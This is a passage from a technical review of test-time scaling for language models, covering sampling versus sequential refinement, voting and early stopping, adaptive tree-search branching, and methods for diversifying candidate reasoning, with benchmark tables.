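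*The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports the opposite, that successive refinement beats independent sampling when both use the same amount of computation. The unit of comparison may explain part of the disagreement. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, but later solutions in a series took fewer tokens, so an equal token budget would have allowed a longer series.

Google has also built parallel sampling into a product. Gu and colleagues describe the Deep Think version of Gemini 2.5 as generating several independent lines of reasoning before it gives one answer. The user sends a single prompt, but the computation resembles a multi-prompt scheme.

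*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of more recent models by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute ran six models, the newest being GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with budgets of millions of tokens per task. A model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another. The table shows how many percentage points this added to the share of tasks with at least one successful submission.

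| Benchmark | Gain from further submissions |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 17.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 14.2 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 6.4 |

These are again gains in coverage. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with a simple message about whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points without it.

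Splitting a fixed budget across several shorter attempts, instead of spending it all on one long attempt, helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. It helped least on tasks in which the model works with files and programs and its earlier actions affect what it can do next. The model has to inspect the files and set up the work again in each attempt, which probably uses up much of that attempt's budget.

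Voting is not always worthwhile on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compares votes over 64 samples with single answers from small models on GPQA Diamond. Althoubi reports that, in these tests, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57 per cent of the questions for one model and 66 per cent for another. On those questions, the model's most common answer was wrong. Overall accuracy need not fall, because voting can help more on the remaining questions than it hurts on these.

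A benchmark can also stop being hard within months. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 88 per cent. Gains measured on older models may be much smaller for newer models on the same problems.

### When to use one call and when to use many

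The more accurate a model's single answers are, the less a vote can add. If a reasoning model is right 98 per cent of the time, eliminating a quarter of its errors raises accuracy by half a percentage point. On 1,000 questions, an eight-way vote would take 7,000 extra calls to gain five correct answers, or 1,400 calls for each. If the model is right 60 per cent of the time and the vote eliminates 16 per cent of its errors, each additional correct answer takes about 110 extra calls.

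A reliable checker makes separate attempts more useful because only one has to be correct. If the program makes the attempts one at a time and stops at the first success, it can also use fewer calls, though it loses the speed of running them all at once. With a first-attempt success rate of 62 per cent and a limit of eight attempts, the average is at most 1 + 0.38 × 7 ≈ 3.7 calls per problem. If the checker also reports what went wrong, continuing the same answer becomes more attractive because the model can use that information.

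One continuing answer is better when later work depends on earlier discoveries, as in a large programming task, provided the history fits in the model's context. McFadyen and colleagues worked around this limit by having the model replace its earlier work with a summary whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. A summary can omit a detail that matters later, but it lets the model continue. Separate calls suit problems that need little preparation and have several plausible starting points, because a new call is not tied to the first approach.

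Independent calls are usually faster than a series of revisions, though a vote has to wait for its slowest calls. In the tests by Agarwal and colleagues, a chain from Qwen3-32B averaged about 11,200 tokens, but the longest of eight averaged 19,300, which takes about 70 per cent longer to write. The program can stop earlier if five of the eight chains have already given the same answer. A tree search is less able to avoid the wait. In the beam search that *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) describes, the evaluator scores the candidates only once all of them are complete, so every step takes as long as its slowest candidate.

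## Measurements of redundant branches and tests of varying their number

A tree search could use less compute by generating fewer candidates where they would mostly repeat each other, if the program can recognise those places in advance.

### How alike the branches are

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured repetition among branches on GSM8K. Using Llama 3.1 8B, they ran a wide beam search that kept 20 partial solutions and generated 20 candidates from each. They then sampled several continuations from the same partial solution through to a final answer and compared them in pairs.

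The comparison used an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. If we picture each list as an arrow, the cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.

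Most pairs of continuations had a similarity above 0.95. This may reflect shared wording as well as repeated reasoning, because two solutions to the same word problem share names, quantities and vocabulary even if they use different methods. To separate the two effects, we would need the typical similarity of two unrelated solutions to one question, which Huang and colleagues don't give. High similarity can also hide the difference between a right continuation and a wrong one, because two continuations that differ in a single digit have nearly the same embedding.

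The number of different final answers is better evidence, because counting them doesn't depend on an embedding. More similar continuations tended to reach fewer different answers, with a moderate average rank correlation of about −0.5. Similarity therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in rank. Few different answers can also mean that the question is easy and every branch is right, in which case the extra branches are still wasted.

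Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with the larger Qwen3-32B and on StrategyQA, although a count of answers is less informative for yes-or-no questions. They also found that when the candidates for the next step resembled each other, their continuations tended to as well. A program can therefore estimate how repetitive a branch will be before expanding it. However, cosine similarity differs from the correlation in the formula for the effective number of candidates, so it doesn't measure how many independent branches a search has.

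### One hard step

A small calculation shows how much varying the number of candidates per step could help. Suppose a solution has five steps and the program can generate 25 candidates in total. A candidate is right with probability 0.9 at four of the steps and 0.2 at the other, and a perfect evaluator continues from a right candidate whenever there is one.

| How the program uses its candidates | Candidates used | Chance of success |
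|---|---|---|
| Five at every step | 25 | 67% |
| Three at each easy step, 13 at the hard one | 25 | 94% |
| Thirteen at an easy step by mistake, three at the others | 25 | 49% |
| One at a time until the evaluator accepts one | About 9 on average, 25 at most | 99% |

With five candidates at every step, the easy steps almost never fail, but the hard one fails a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Moving two of the five candidates from each easy step to the hard one makes the program more likely to succeed, but it has to identify the hard step. If it picks the wrong one, it does worse than with a fixed number, and it has to pick correctly at least 41 per cent of the time to do as well on average.

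The policy in the last row needs no prediction, because the program moves on once it has a good candidate. This is the best policy if the evaluator is reliable, but with one that accepts wrong steps, the program may stop generating candidates too early at the step where it needs more. Many methods therefore rely on some other signal.

### Fewer branches where candidates agree

Huang and colleagues base their rule on how much the candidates for a step differ from each other, whereas CARD sets the number of thoughts from a question's estimated difficulty. Their rule modifies a beam search that normally generates four candidates from each partial solution and keeps the best four overall (k = 4 and b = 4).

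1. The model writes four candidate next steps from a partial solution.
2. The program calculates 1 minus the cosine similarity for each of the six pairs and takes the average. It uses the model's own internal numbers for the last token of each candidate, so it needs no separate embedding model.
3. It rescales these averages across all the partial solutions at that level, so that the least varied set of candidates gets 0 and the most varied gets 1.
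4. If a set scores below 0.5, the program keeps only its two best candidates, according to the evaluator, and generates two continuations from each instead of four.

A repetitive step therefore leads to at most four new candidates instead of sixteen. Because of the rescaling, the rule compares steps only with their neighbours, so the most varied set gets the full number even if it consists of near copies, and the least varied set loses half however varied it is.

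Huang and colleagues motivate the rule with a bound on how many samples are enough to estimate the remaining uncertainty about the final answer:

n ≥ (2 × min(L²U, R²/4)/ε² + 2R/(3ε)) × ln(2/δ).

Here U is the variance of the candidates' embeddings, R is the logarithm of the number of possible answers, ε is the acceptable error and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. L limits how quickly the uncertainty about the answer can change as the embedding changes. With ten possible answers, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, ten samples are enough when the candidates are identical, and 41 are enough in the worst case. The rule uses two and four, so the theory supports taking more samples when the candidates differ more, but not these particular numbers. The theory also gives no reason to take fewer samples where changing one digit leads to a different answer, because L is then very large. Huang and colleagues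 acknowledge both this and the lack of a bound on the risk of discarding a correct branch.

They tested the rule on beam search and on Monte Carlo tree search, which Wei and colleagues trace to game playing. Monte Carlo tree search repeatedly picks a promising or little-explored partial solution, extends it, and uses the new score to update every earlier step on that path. The table gives some of the results with the model's own confidence as the evaluator.

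| Model, search and test | Full width | Tokens | With the rule | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo, MATH-500 | 88.0% | 134,470 | 89.0% | 14,120 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam, MATH-500 | 86.7% | 10,050 | 85.0% | 7,520 |
| Qwen3-32B, Monte Carlo, AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 62,770 | 23.3% | 43,530 |
| Qwen3-32B, beam, AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 33,610 | 40.0% | 24,500 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, beam, GSM8K | 89.2% | 3,120 | 88.0% | 2,580 |
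| Llama 3.1 8B, Monte Carlo, AIME 2024 | 7.8% | 53,090 | 6.1% | 19,020 |

The saving in the first row is 90 per cent, partly because the original search was so wasteful. Even after the cut, Monte Carlo tree search used more tokens than an ordinary beam search that scored almost as well. Across all 24 combinations of model, evaluator, search and mathematics test, the median saving was about 31 per cent. Accuracy rose in ten combinations, fell in ten and stayed the same in four. With Llama and beam search, it fell in five of six cases, by at most 2.2 points. The 2024 AIME has only 30 questions, so its results are weak evidence either way, and the gain from 33.3 to 40.0 per cent amounts to two questions.

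The rule also cut token use by 25 to 48 per cent with GPT-4o. That model's internal numbers are not public, so the program used the variation in the evaluator's scores instead. On StrategyQA, accuracy with Qwen3-32B rose from 64.3 to 72.0 per cent. Pruning can raise accuracy in these tests because it changes which solutions remain in the vote that decides the final answer.

The main comparisons don't include a search that uses two candidates at every step. When Huang and colleagues raised the threshold on GSM8K so that the rule applied to more steps, token use fell and accuracy hardly changed. A smaller fixed number might therefore have done nearly as well there without measuring similarity. The rule also saved much less, 4 to 8 per cent, on REBASE, a search that already varies its branching by generating more continuations from higher-scoring partial solutions.

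### Stopping when answers agree

In a vote, the program can use the answers themselves to decide when to stop sampling. *Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which samples one chain at a time. It uses the vote counts of the top two answers to estimate the probability that the leader really is the more likely of the two, and stops when this exceeds 95 per cent.

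The estimate is 1 minus the chance of getting v₂ heads or fewer in v₁ + v₂ + 1 tosses of a fair coin. It is 94 per cent after three matching answers, so the program continues, and 97 per cent after a fourth, so the program stops. If one answer differs, the leader needs six votes before the program stops. The estimate is 50 per cent when two answers have four votes each, and the program keeps sampling until it reaches the cap.

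Aggarwal and colleagues tested this stopping rule on 17 sets of questions, with a cap of 40 samples for everything except programming. On average, it needed 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed vote and lost less than 0.1 points of accuracy. GPT-3.5 needed 10 samples per question, while the weaker Vicuna-13B needed 22 because its answers agreed less often. On GSM8K, the rule with an average of ten samples per question was about 3 points more accurate than a vote that always took ten. The models are old, but the rule's arithmetic doesn't depend on the model. Its main drawback is delay, because the calls can't run in parallel.

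When answers agree, more votes are unlikely to change the result, but it can still be wrong. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, used a cruder stopping rule that ended a tree search as soon as two completed solutions had the same answer. On AIME problems with Qwen3-14B, 97 per cent of searches ended this way, and only 40 per cent of those were correct. Requiring four matching answers raised that share to 48 per cent, but overall accuracy rose only from 40.7 to 41.5 per cent, while token use more than doubled, from 33,100 to 73,800.

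### A new answer or a better one

When a program can test an answer, as with computer code, a search method can use its next model call to go wider by asking for a new answer, or deeper by showing the model an earlier answer with its test results and asking for a revision. *Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025) introduces AB-MCTS (adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search), which makes this choice at every call, so no answer has a fixed number of branches.

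For each option, the program keeps a probability distribution over the next answer's score. It draws one number at random from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. This is usually an option with good results, but sometimes it is one the program has rarely tried, because that option's distribution is wide. Each new score narrows the distributions. If the chosen option is to go deeper from an existing answer, the program chooses again in the same way between writing a new revision of that answer and continuing from one of its existing revisions.

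The table gives results for GPT-4o with 128 calls per problem. In ARC-AGI puzzles, the model has to work out a rule from a few coloured grids. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search generated five branches each time it extended an answer.

| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 37.8% | 37.9% | 15.0% |
| Repeated revision | 37.8% | 30.1% | 8.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search, five branches | 36.7% | 37.5% | 9.0% |
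| AB-MCTS | 38.9% | 40.6% | 12.3% |

AB-MCTS did slightly better than the other methods on the two programming tests, but independent answers did best on ARC-AGI. With DeepSeek-V3, though, the five-branch search scored 43.2 per cent on LiveCodeBench and AB-MCTS scored 43.0. These differences are small for a much more complicated method. But when Inoue and colleagues extended the ARC-AGI test with DeepSeek-V3 to 512 calls, independent answers began to level off and AB-MCTS overtook them.

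Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* reports a similar test with o4-mini, a reasoning model, on 120 tasks from the harder ARC-AGI-2. With 250 calls per task, independent answers reached a coverage of 23 per cent and AB-MCTS reached 27.5 per cent, a difference of about five tasks. The gap widened after about 50 calls. A version that combined three models reached a coverage of over 30 per cent, but solved only 19.2 per cent of tasks when the program had to choose two answers to submit.

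AB-MCTS has done badly with small budgets and weaker feedback. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, tested it on the hardest problems in MATH-500 with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B it averaged 32.6 per cent, while independent answers averaged 42.7 per cent. Miyamoto and colleagues attribute this to the method having only a trained evaluator's scores, rather than the results of running a program, and too few tokens to benefit from what it learned.

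### Budgets and width limits

A new branch that starts near the end of the budget is worth little, because the program can't afford to finish it. Miyamoto and colleagues therefore let the remaining budget control the branching. They define ρ as the share of the token budget still unspent. The score for adding a branch to a partial solution is

mean of the existing branches' scores + ρ × variance of those scores.

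Two branches with scores of 0.2 and 0.9 have a mean of 0.55 and a variance of 0.12. Adding a third branch scores 0.67 at the start of the search but only 0.56 with a tenth of the budget left, so the program becomes more likely to continue an existing branch. As the budget runs down, the usual bonus for little-explored branches also shrinks and a bonus for branches closer to a final answer grows, which have the same effect.

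The table gives average accuracy over the three budgets on the same MATH-500 problems.

| Model | Independent answers | Monte Carlo tree search | Budget-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |

The ordinary tree search did worse than independent answers with all three models, and the budget-guided search did better, though only barely with Llama. When Miyamoto and colleagues added only variable branching to the ordinary search, average accuracy fell by 1 point with Llama and 3 with Qwen2.5. Variable branching helped mainly in combination with the shrinking exploration bonus.

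Two features of the test favour the search. The budget counts only the tokens that the main model writes, although the evaluator also writes an analysis of each step. Every method also returned its highest-scoring answer instead of taking a vote, and voting is the baseline that many search methods fail to beat. The researchers also report gains on physics problems, but there the evaluator scored partial solutions by how often they led to the known correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have.

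They also switched off Qwen3-32B's reasoning, because it would have used up much of the budget. Without it, the best result on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 was 35 per cent, with 30,000 tokens. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, the same model with reasoning on solved 85 per cent of these problems by a vote over eight chains. The chains averaged 11,200 tokens each, so a single chain would usually fit within the two larger budgets. For a model that can reason, one long chain may therefore be a better use of a fixed budget than any of these searches.

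Xu and colleagues addressed the same problem, too many branches near the start, by limiting how many partial solutions each level of the tree can hold. Their program adds one candidate at a time. Once there are eight partial solutions with three steps, it can't create another of that length by going back to an earlier step, but it can still return to any of those eight. On mathematics and logic problems, solutions from the Qwen3 models had at most 16 steps of 512 tokens. With the width limit alone, a search for 16 complete solutions generates at most 8 × 16 + 16 = 144 steps. A full tree with only two branches at every step would have 65,536 endings.

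Prefix deletion, an optional addition, removes every partial solution that shares its first step with a solution the program has just completed. This makes room for solutions that begin differently. The table gives average accuracy and token counts for Qwen3-14B on two years of AIME problems, logic puzzles and programming.

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Best of ten independent answers | 39.4% | 22,130 |
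| Beam search, b = 4, k = 2 | 41.3% | 20,760 |
| Width limit only | 41.7% | 20,940 |
| Beam search, b = 4, k = 4 | 40.7% | 47,910 |
| Width limit and deletion | 44.9% | 43,020 |
| Width limit, deletion and early stopping | 45.7% | 29,650 |

Xu and colleagues credit the width limit with most of the improvement, but with equal token use it was only 0.4 points better than beam search. Deletion made a larger difference, adding 3 points and bringing the result to 4 points above a beam search that used slightly more tokens. Forcing the search to restart with a different first step seems to have helped more than controlling the number of branches, so this is partly a test of more varied candidates.

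Going back sometimes led to a correct answer. Of the 60 runs in which the full method solved an AIME 2024 problem, ten had first reached a wrong answer. But the token counts again leave out the evaluator, Qwen3-14B with its reasoning switched on, which checked every step. Independent answers need far fewer of these checks. The search was also slower in a separate test with Llama 3.1 8B, taking 8.3 seconds per problem, compared with 1.2 for independent answers and 2.7 for beam search.

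### The best number of candidates

Unlike the early experiments, these papers also include tests that change only k. When Xu and colleagues ran beam search with two partial solutions, increasing the candidates for each from one to two raised accuracy from 35.8 to 39.5 per cent. With four partial solutions, increasing the candidates for each from two to four lowered accuracy from 41.3 to 40.7 per cent and more than doubled the number of tokens used. Miyamoto and colleagues tried two, three and five candidates in ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with a budget of 15,000 tokens, and two worked best.

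The fall of 0.6 points could be due to chance, and neither group tried many settings. Still, both results suggest that a second candidate is often worth the extra computation and that further ones may not be, at least for models of this size with imperfect evaluators. The result of Miyamoto and colleagues also depends on their token budget. When tokens are limited, each extra candidate leaves fewer tokens for later steps, so a larger k means a shallower search.

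A larger call budget can shift the balance between generating new answers and other uses of the calls in either direction. On ARC-AGI, new answers were the best use of 128 calls but not of 512. The number of votes needed also depends on the model, with Vicuna-13B needing twice as many as GPT-3.5 before its answers settled. In the worked example, the best number of candidates is three at one step and 13 at another step of the same solution.

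The task has some influence, since ARC-AGI favoured new answers over revisions with both models that Inoue and colleagues tested, but it narrows the choice of branching factor very little. For writing programs, Wei and colleagues list a typical range of 5 to 50 samples. A user who copies a branching factor from a paper on the same task, but with a different model or budget, could easily choose one several times too high.

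## Experiments that make the candidate thoughts more different

Several groups have kept the number of candidates roughly fixed and changed how the program gets them. A gain in such a test can't come from having more candidates, but it may come from having better candidates rather than more different ones, because an instruction that leads to a different approach may also lead to a more reliable one.

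### Wording and approach

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest way to make candidates differ, but it affects every token. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model starts a solution with algebra 98 per cent of the time and with geometry 2 per cent of the time. A temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At 1.5, odds of 49 to 1 become 13 to 1, so geometry still appears in only 7 per cent of solutions. The higher temperature also makes arithmetic errors more likely. If the model writes each digit correctly with probability 0.999 and there is one wrong alternative, the probability falls to 0.990, and the chance of writing 100 such digits without an error falls from 90 to 37 per cent. Many of the other tokens are words with several acceptable substitutes, so much of the added variety is in the wording.

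Real models can favor one approach this heavily. Handa, Parmar and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 solutions to one competition problem in *GuidedSampling*, and 892 of them relied on the same inequality, which consistently led to a wrong answer.

*p-less Sampling* (2025) reports that with most sampling methods, high temperatures sharply increase diversity but reduce accuracy on mathematics and logic. Mixing temperatures may work better than raising a single one. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) cites earlier work in which spreading samples evenly over a range of temperatures helped substantially without extra compute, although most users still choose one temperature.

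The usual measures of diversity often fail to distinguish wording from approach. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether pairs of correct solutions to the same problem used the same approach. They then had a model reword solutions without changing the approach. On both word overlap and cosine similarity, the reworded pairs scored as more different than pairs that used different approaches. This is another reason to be cautious about the high similarity that Huang and colleagues measured between branches.

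### How training narrows the answers

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to be helpful and accurate. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how this further training reduces the diversity of a model's answers. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks from 13 versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers published a copy after each training stage.

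Training the reasoning version on worked answers from two other models removed 62 per cent of its diversity in meaning. Later stages changed little, and 38 per cent remained at the end. The ordinary assistant version, trained on more varied data, lost its diversity more gradually but finished with 34 per cent. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model left 93 per cent.

In the reasoning version's short stories, the score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Switching off the model's reasoning did not restore the lost diversity. But Karouzos and colleagues compared only final answers, so the reasoning behind them may have varied more.

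Some of this loss is desirable, because wrong answers also add variety. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on an instruction-following test but only 38 per cent on a programming test. On GSM8K, the base model got 56 per cent of single answers right and the narrower reasoning version got 93 per cent. The reasoning version lost essentially no coverage, which was 94 to 97 per cent with 16 answers for every version.

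Lee and colleagues counted approaches directly, using a judge model that agreed with human labels 85 per cent of the time. For Qwen2.5-3B, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions from 2.3 to 1.8. It also raised single-answer accuracy from 15 to 28 per cent and coverage with 32 answers from 60 to 64 per cent. Three methods that rewarded varied wording or equations during training did not solve the problem, and with the 7B model all three left fewer approaches than ordinary reinforcement learning.

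Raising the temperature adds less diversity once training has narrowed the range of a model's outputs. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on games at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3, before and after fine-tuning. Each increase in temperature added much less diversity to the fine-tuned version. Several groups have therefore tried varying the prompt instead.

### Naming the approaches

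In *Diversity of Thought Improves Reasoning Abilities of LLMs*, Naik, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) asked a model 100 times to name ways to solve a type of problem, such as working backwards or eliminating options, and kept the three or five most frequent suggestions. They combined these with personas, such as "Thinking like Alan Turing", and selected the combinations that did best on fewer than 20 trial questions. Where the prompt included worked examples, a model rewrote them to match each approach.

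Their first method, DIV-SE, makes a separate call for each approach and takes a vote among the answers. The second, IDIV-SE, puts all the approaches into one call and takes a vote among the answers in the reply. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy without worked examples. In the block puzzles, the model must plan moves that rearrange stacks of blocks. In graph colouring, it must colour points so that no two connected points share a colour.

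| Task | One chain of thought | IDIV-SE | DIV-SE | Points lost by sharing a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 70.5% | 71.7% | 80.3% | 8.7 |
| MATH, counting and probability | 62.2% | 72.0% | 79.1% | 7.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.6% | 82.5% | 81.7% | −0.8 |
| Three blocks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 12.0 |
| Four or five blocks | 40.0% | 57.0% | 69.6% | 12.6 |
| Graph colouring | 15.0% | 74.0% | 97.0% | 23.0 |

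Sharing a call lowered scores by 7 to 23 points on every dataset except CommonsenseQA, where neither method helped much. One likely reason is that an early mistake influences later answers. Naik and colleagues took algebra questions on which all five approaches in a shared call gave the same wrong answer, and reran the last two approaches in a separate session. They estimate that errors had spread from one approach to the next in about 6 per cent of cases.

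DIV-SE also beat ordinary voting with the same number of calls. Three repeated chains solved 66 per cent of the three-block puzzles and 38 per cent of the larger ones, well below DIV-SE with three approaches. With GPT-3.5 on AQuA, five repeated chains scored 63.4 per cent and DIV-SE scored 72.8. The graph-colouring scores are less comparable, because an outside program picked out a correct colouring whenever there was one, and Naik and colleagues mention using it only for their own two methods.

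Much of the gain seems to come from better prompts rather than from diversity. On the larger block puzzles, the best single combination of persona and approach scored 58.8 per cent, which accounts for 19 of the 30 points that DIV-SE added. On AQuA with GPT-3.5 and worked examples, the persona of a renowned mathematician raised accuracy from 57.5 to 65.8 per cent, more than half of the total gain.

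The methods also need a model that can follow the instructions. GPT-3.5 solved 6 per cent of the three-block puzzles and under 1 per cent of the larger ones, and neither method improved these results. Without worked examples, LLaMA-2 70B scored 31 per cent on AQuA with one chain, 32 with DIV-SE and 27 with IDIV-SE.

### Choosing a varied set of prompts

*Dipper* (Hu, Lau and colleagues, 2024) came closer to separating the effect of better prompts from that of greater diversity. It compared votes over seven answers from Qwen2-MATH-1.5B on MATH. Seven answers to the ordinary prompt scored 55.8 per cent. Seven answers to one reasoning prompt scored 56.6 per cent on average across seven such prompts. One answer to each of those seven prompts scored 57.3 per cent. Better prompts and greater diversity therefore each added less than one point, or roughly four of the 480 test questions.

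Dipper itself starts with 200 prompts written by GPT-4o and chooses a set that is both accurate and varied. It estimates each prompt's accuracy on 20 questions and turns the prompt into an embedding. Two embeddings, again pictured as arrows but now of length 1, span a parallelogram whose area is largest when they are at right angles. With a cosine similarity of 0.96 the area is 0.28, and with 0.5 it is 0.87. More arrows span a volume in the same way. The program adds prompts one at a time to maximize

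log(volume²) + α × sum of the prompts' accuracies,

where α sets how much accuracy counts relative to diversity.

With nine votes on MATH, Dipper raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy from 45.4 to 49.3 per cent and Qwen3-1.7B's from 51.7 to 54.5. Choosing the nine most accurate prompts without regard to diversity gave 47.8 and 53.0, so diversity accounts for about 1.5 points of each gain. However, the estimates of each prompt's accuracy are very rough, because they come from 20 questions, which gives a standard error of 11 points for a prompt that is right half the time.

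Choosing prompts for diversity alone worked less well. Hu and colleagues checked how well the formula predicted the accuracy of a set of prompts. The correlation was highest, up to 0.8, at intermediate values of α, and lower when the formula left out accuracy or gave it too much weight. On a word-sorting task with Llama 3.1 8B, Dipper scored 38.8 per cent with three votes, below the 42.1 per cent for three repeated answers. Dipper was still slightly behind with five votes but ahead with seven.

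### Listing ideas before solving

Dipper uses the same prompts for a whole set of questions, while GuidedSampling finds new ideas for each question. The model names theorems or concepts that might help, one at a time, and is given the earlier ones each time. The program then divides 100 solutions equally among the ideas. On the problem where 892 of 1,000 ordinary solutions used the same inequality, only 77 did so with this method.

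Handa and colleagues tested two 3B models and Gemma 3 27B. On average, coverage with 50 solutions rose by 21.8 points on MATH, 11.9 on GPQA Diamond, 11.3 on HumanEval and 3.1 on OlympiadBench. These four gains average 12 points, though the paper gives overall averages of 16 and about 21.6 per cent in different places. The researchers chose the best number of ideas after seeing the results, which favours their method.

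Larger gains in coverage did not come with larger increases in the number of different concepts in the solutions. On MATH, where coverage rose most, the number of concepts rose only from 3.54 to 3.66. On HumanEval, it rose from 2.66 to 3.87, but coverage rose half as much as on MATH. The solutions may have been more evenly spread over the concepts, or the named theorem may have served as a useful hint.

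An idea can also be a bad hint. According to the paper's theorem, the method is sure to help if more than half of the ideas are relevant and a relevant idea at least doubles the chance of a correct solution. Qwen2.5-3B produced only 1.13 different ideas per HumanEval problem, and its coverage was lower than with repeated sampling. When it used ideas from Llama 3.2 3B, which produced an average of 7.58 per problem, its coverage was 3.7 points higher than with repeated sampling. On CommonsenseQA, where there are no theorems to name, the method lowered Qwen's coverage by 3.3 points.

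Too many ideas also lowered coverage, because each one got too few solutions. Later ideas tended to be slightly worse. Solutions based on the first idea were right 19.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for those based on the fifth.

### Varied reflections

*Enhancing Language Model Agents Using Diversity of Thoughts* (Lingam, Omidvar Tehrani and colleagues, 2025) varies what a model writes after a failure. Its method, DoT, builds on Reflexion, though its name is similar to the title of the paper that introduced DIV-SE. When a program fails its tests, the model writes several different diagnoses, called reflections, in one call and then tries a new solution based on each. With existing methods, the reflections were very repetitive, and on one programming problem only 8 of 111 were different.

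The table gives results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 40 hard programming problems. LATS is a Monte Carlo tree search that also uses reflections.

| Method | Solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 42.5% | $0.18 |
| Reflexion | 42.5% | $1.59 |
| LATS | 42.5% | $14.75 |
| DoT | 50.0% | $3.18 |

DoT solved three more problems than LATS for about a fifth of the price, but it cost twice as much as Reflexion. With the reasoning model o1, DoT solved 72.5 per cent of the problems for $33.47, while Reflexion solved 62 per cent for $24.24.

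Writing the reflections as a list in one call worked better and cost less than writing them one at a time. GPT-4o solved 95.1 per cent of HumanEval problems for $1.01 with the list, and 93.3 per cent for $1.57 with separate calls. Lists can therefore be less repetitive than Sharon suggests, at least when the prompt explicitly asks for variety.

Lingam and colleagues also added diversity to Tree of Thoughts in the Game of 24. They showed GPT-4 the earlier moves and told it to propose different ones. The success rate rose from 69 to 82 per cent, and the paper is often cited for this 13-point gain. A difference this large on 100 puzzles is probably not due to chance, but other researchers had measured 74 per cent for the ordinary tree. The new prompt may also have led the model to list more moves, but Lingam and colleagues report neither the number of thoughts nor the cost for this test.

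### Action templates

*STATe-of-Thoughts* determines how branches will differ before the model starts writing. A controller picks several actions from a prepared list, such as giving an example or discussing a particular subtopic. The program then starts the next step with matching words, such as "For example", and the model continues from there. In a test on persuasive arguments, 99.7 per cent of steps had the intended structure.

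For creative writing, the actions were personality traits and the age of the intended audience. Each method generated eight responses per prompt with Qwen3-30B, and a trained model counted how many were really different.

| Method | Different responses, temperature 0.5 | Different responses, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought per response | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| The same, with the actions listed in the prompt | 2.98 | 3.76 |
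| Tree of Thoughts | 1.97 | 2.78 |
| STATe-of-Thoughts | 4.24 | 4.94 |

Templates at the low temperature produced more variety than any other method at the high one. Listing the actions in the prompt helped much less than forcing the opening words. The quality score also rose, from 2.40 for Tree of Thoughts to 3.73 at a temperature of 1.0. But across methods, this score tracks diversity so closely that it may not be an independent check.

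The trees in this test had only one step, so the test measured branching but not search. It also doesn't show that templates would help in mathematics, where a forced opening may lead the model away from the only workable method. The technique needs control over the start of the model's reply, which the providers of GPT, Claude and Gemini do not offer.

### Removing repeated thoughts

A program can also let the model repeat itself and then delete the repeats. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, Hamm and Ajanovic (2026) had the model judge, yes or no, whether each new thought was novel compared with a list of earlier ones, and the program dropped those that were not. This reduces the number of thoughts but doesn't make the remaining ones more varied.

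The table gives results for Qwen3-14B with reasoning on, using depth-first search on 50 problems of each kind. The model wrote each action and its result either in one call or in two separate calls.

| Problems | Calls per step | Solved, full tree | Tokens | Solved, pruned tree | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | One | 47 | 330,000 | 42 | 18,000 |
| Blocks | Two | 45 | 686,000 | 33 | 43,000 |
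| Deliveries | One | 47 | 69,000 | 48 | 9,000 |
| Deliveries | Two | 48 | 204,000 | 24 | 43,000 |
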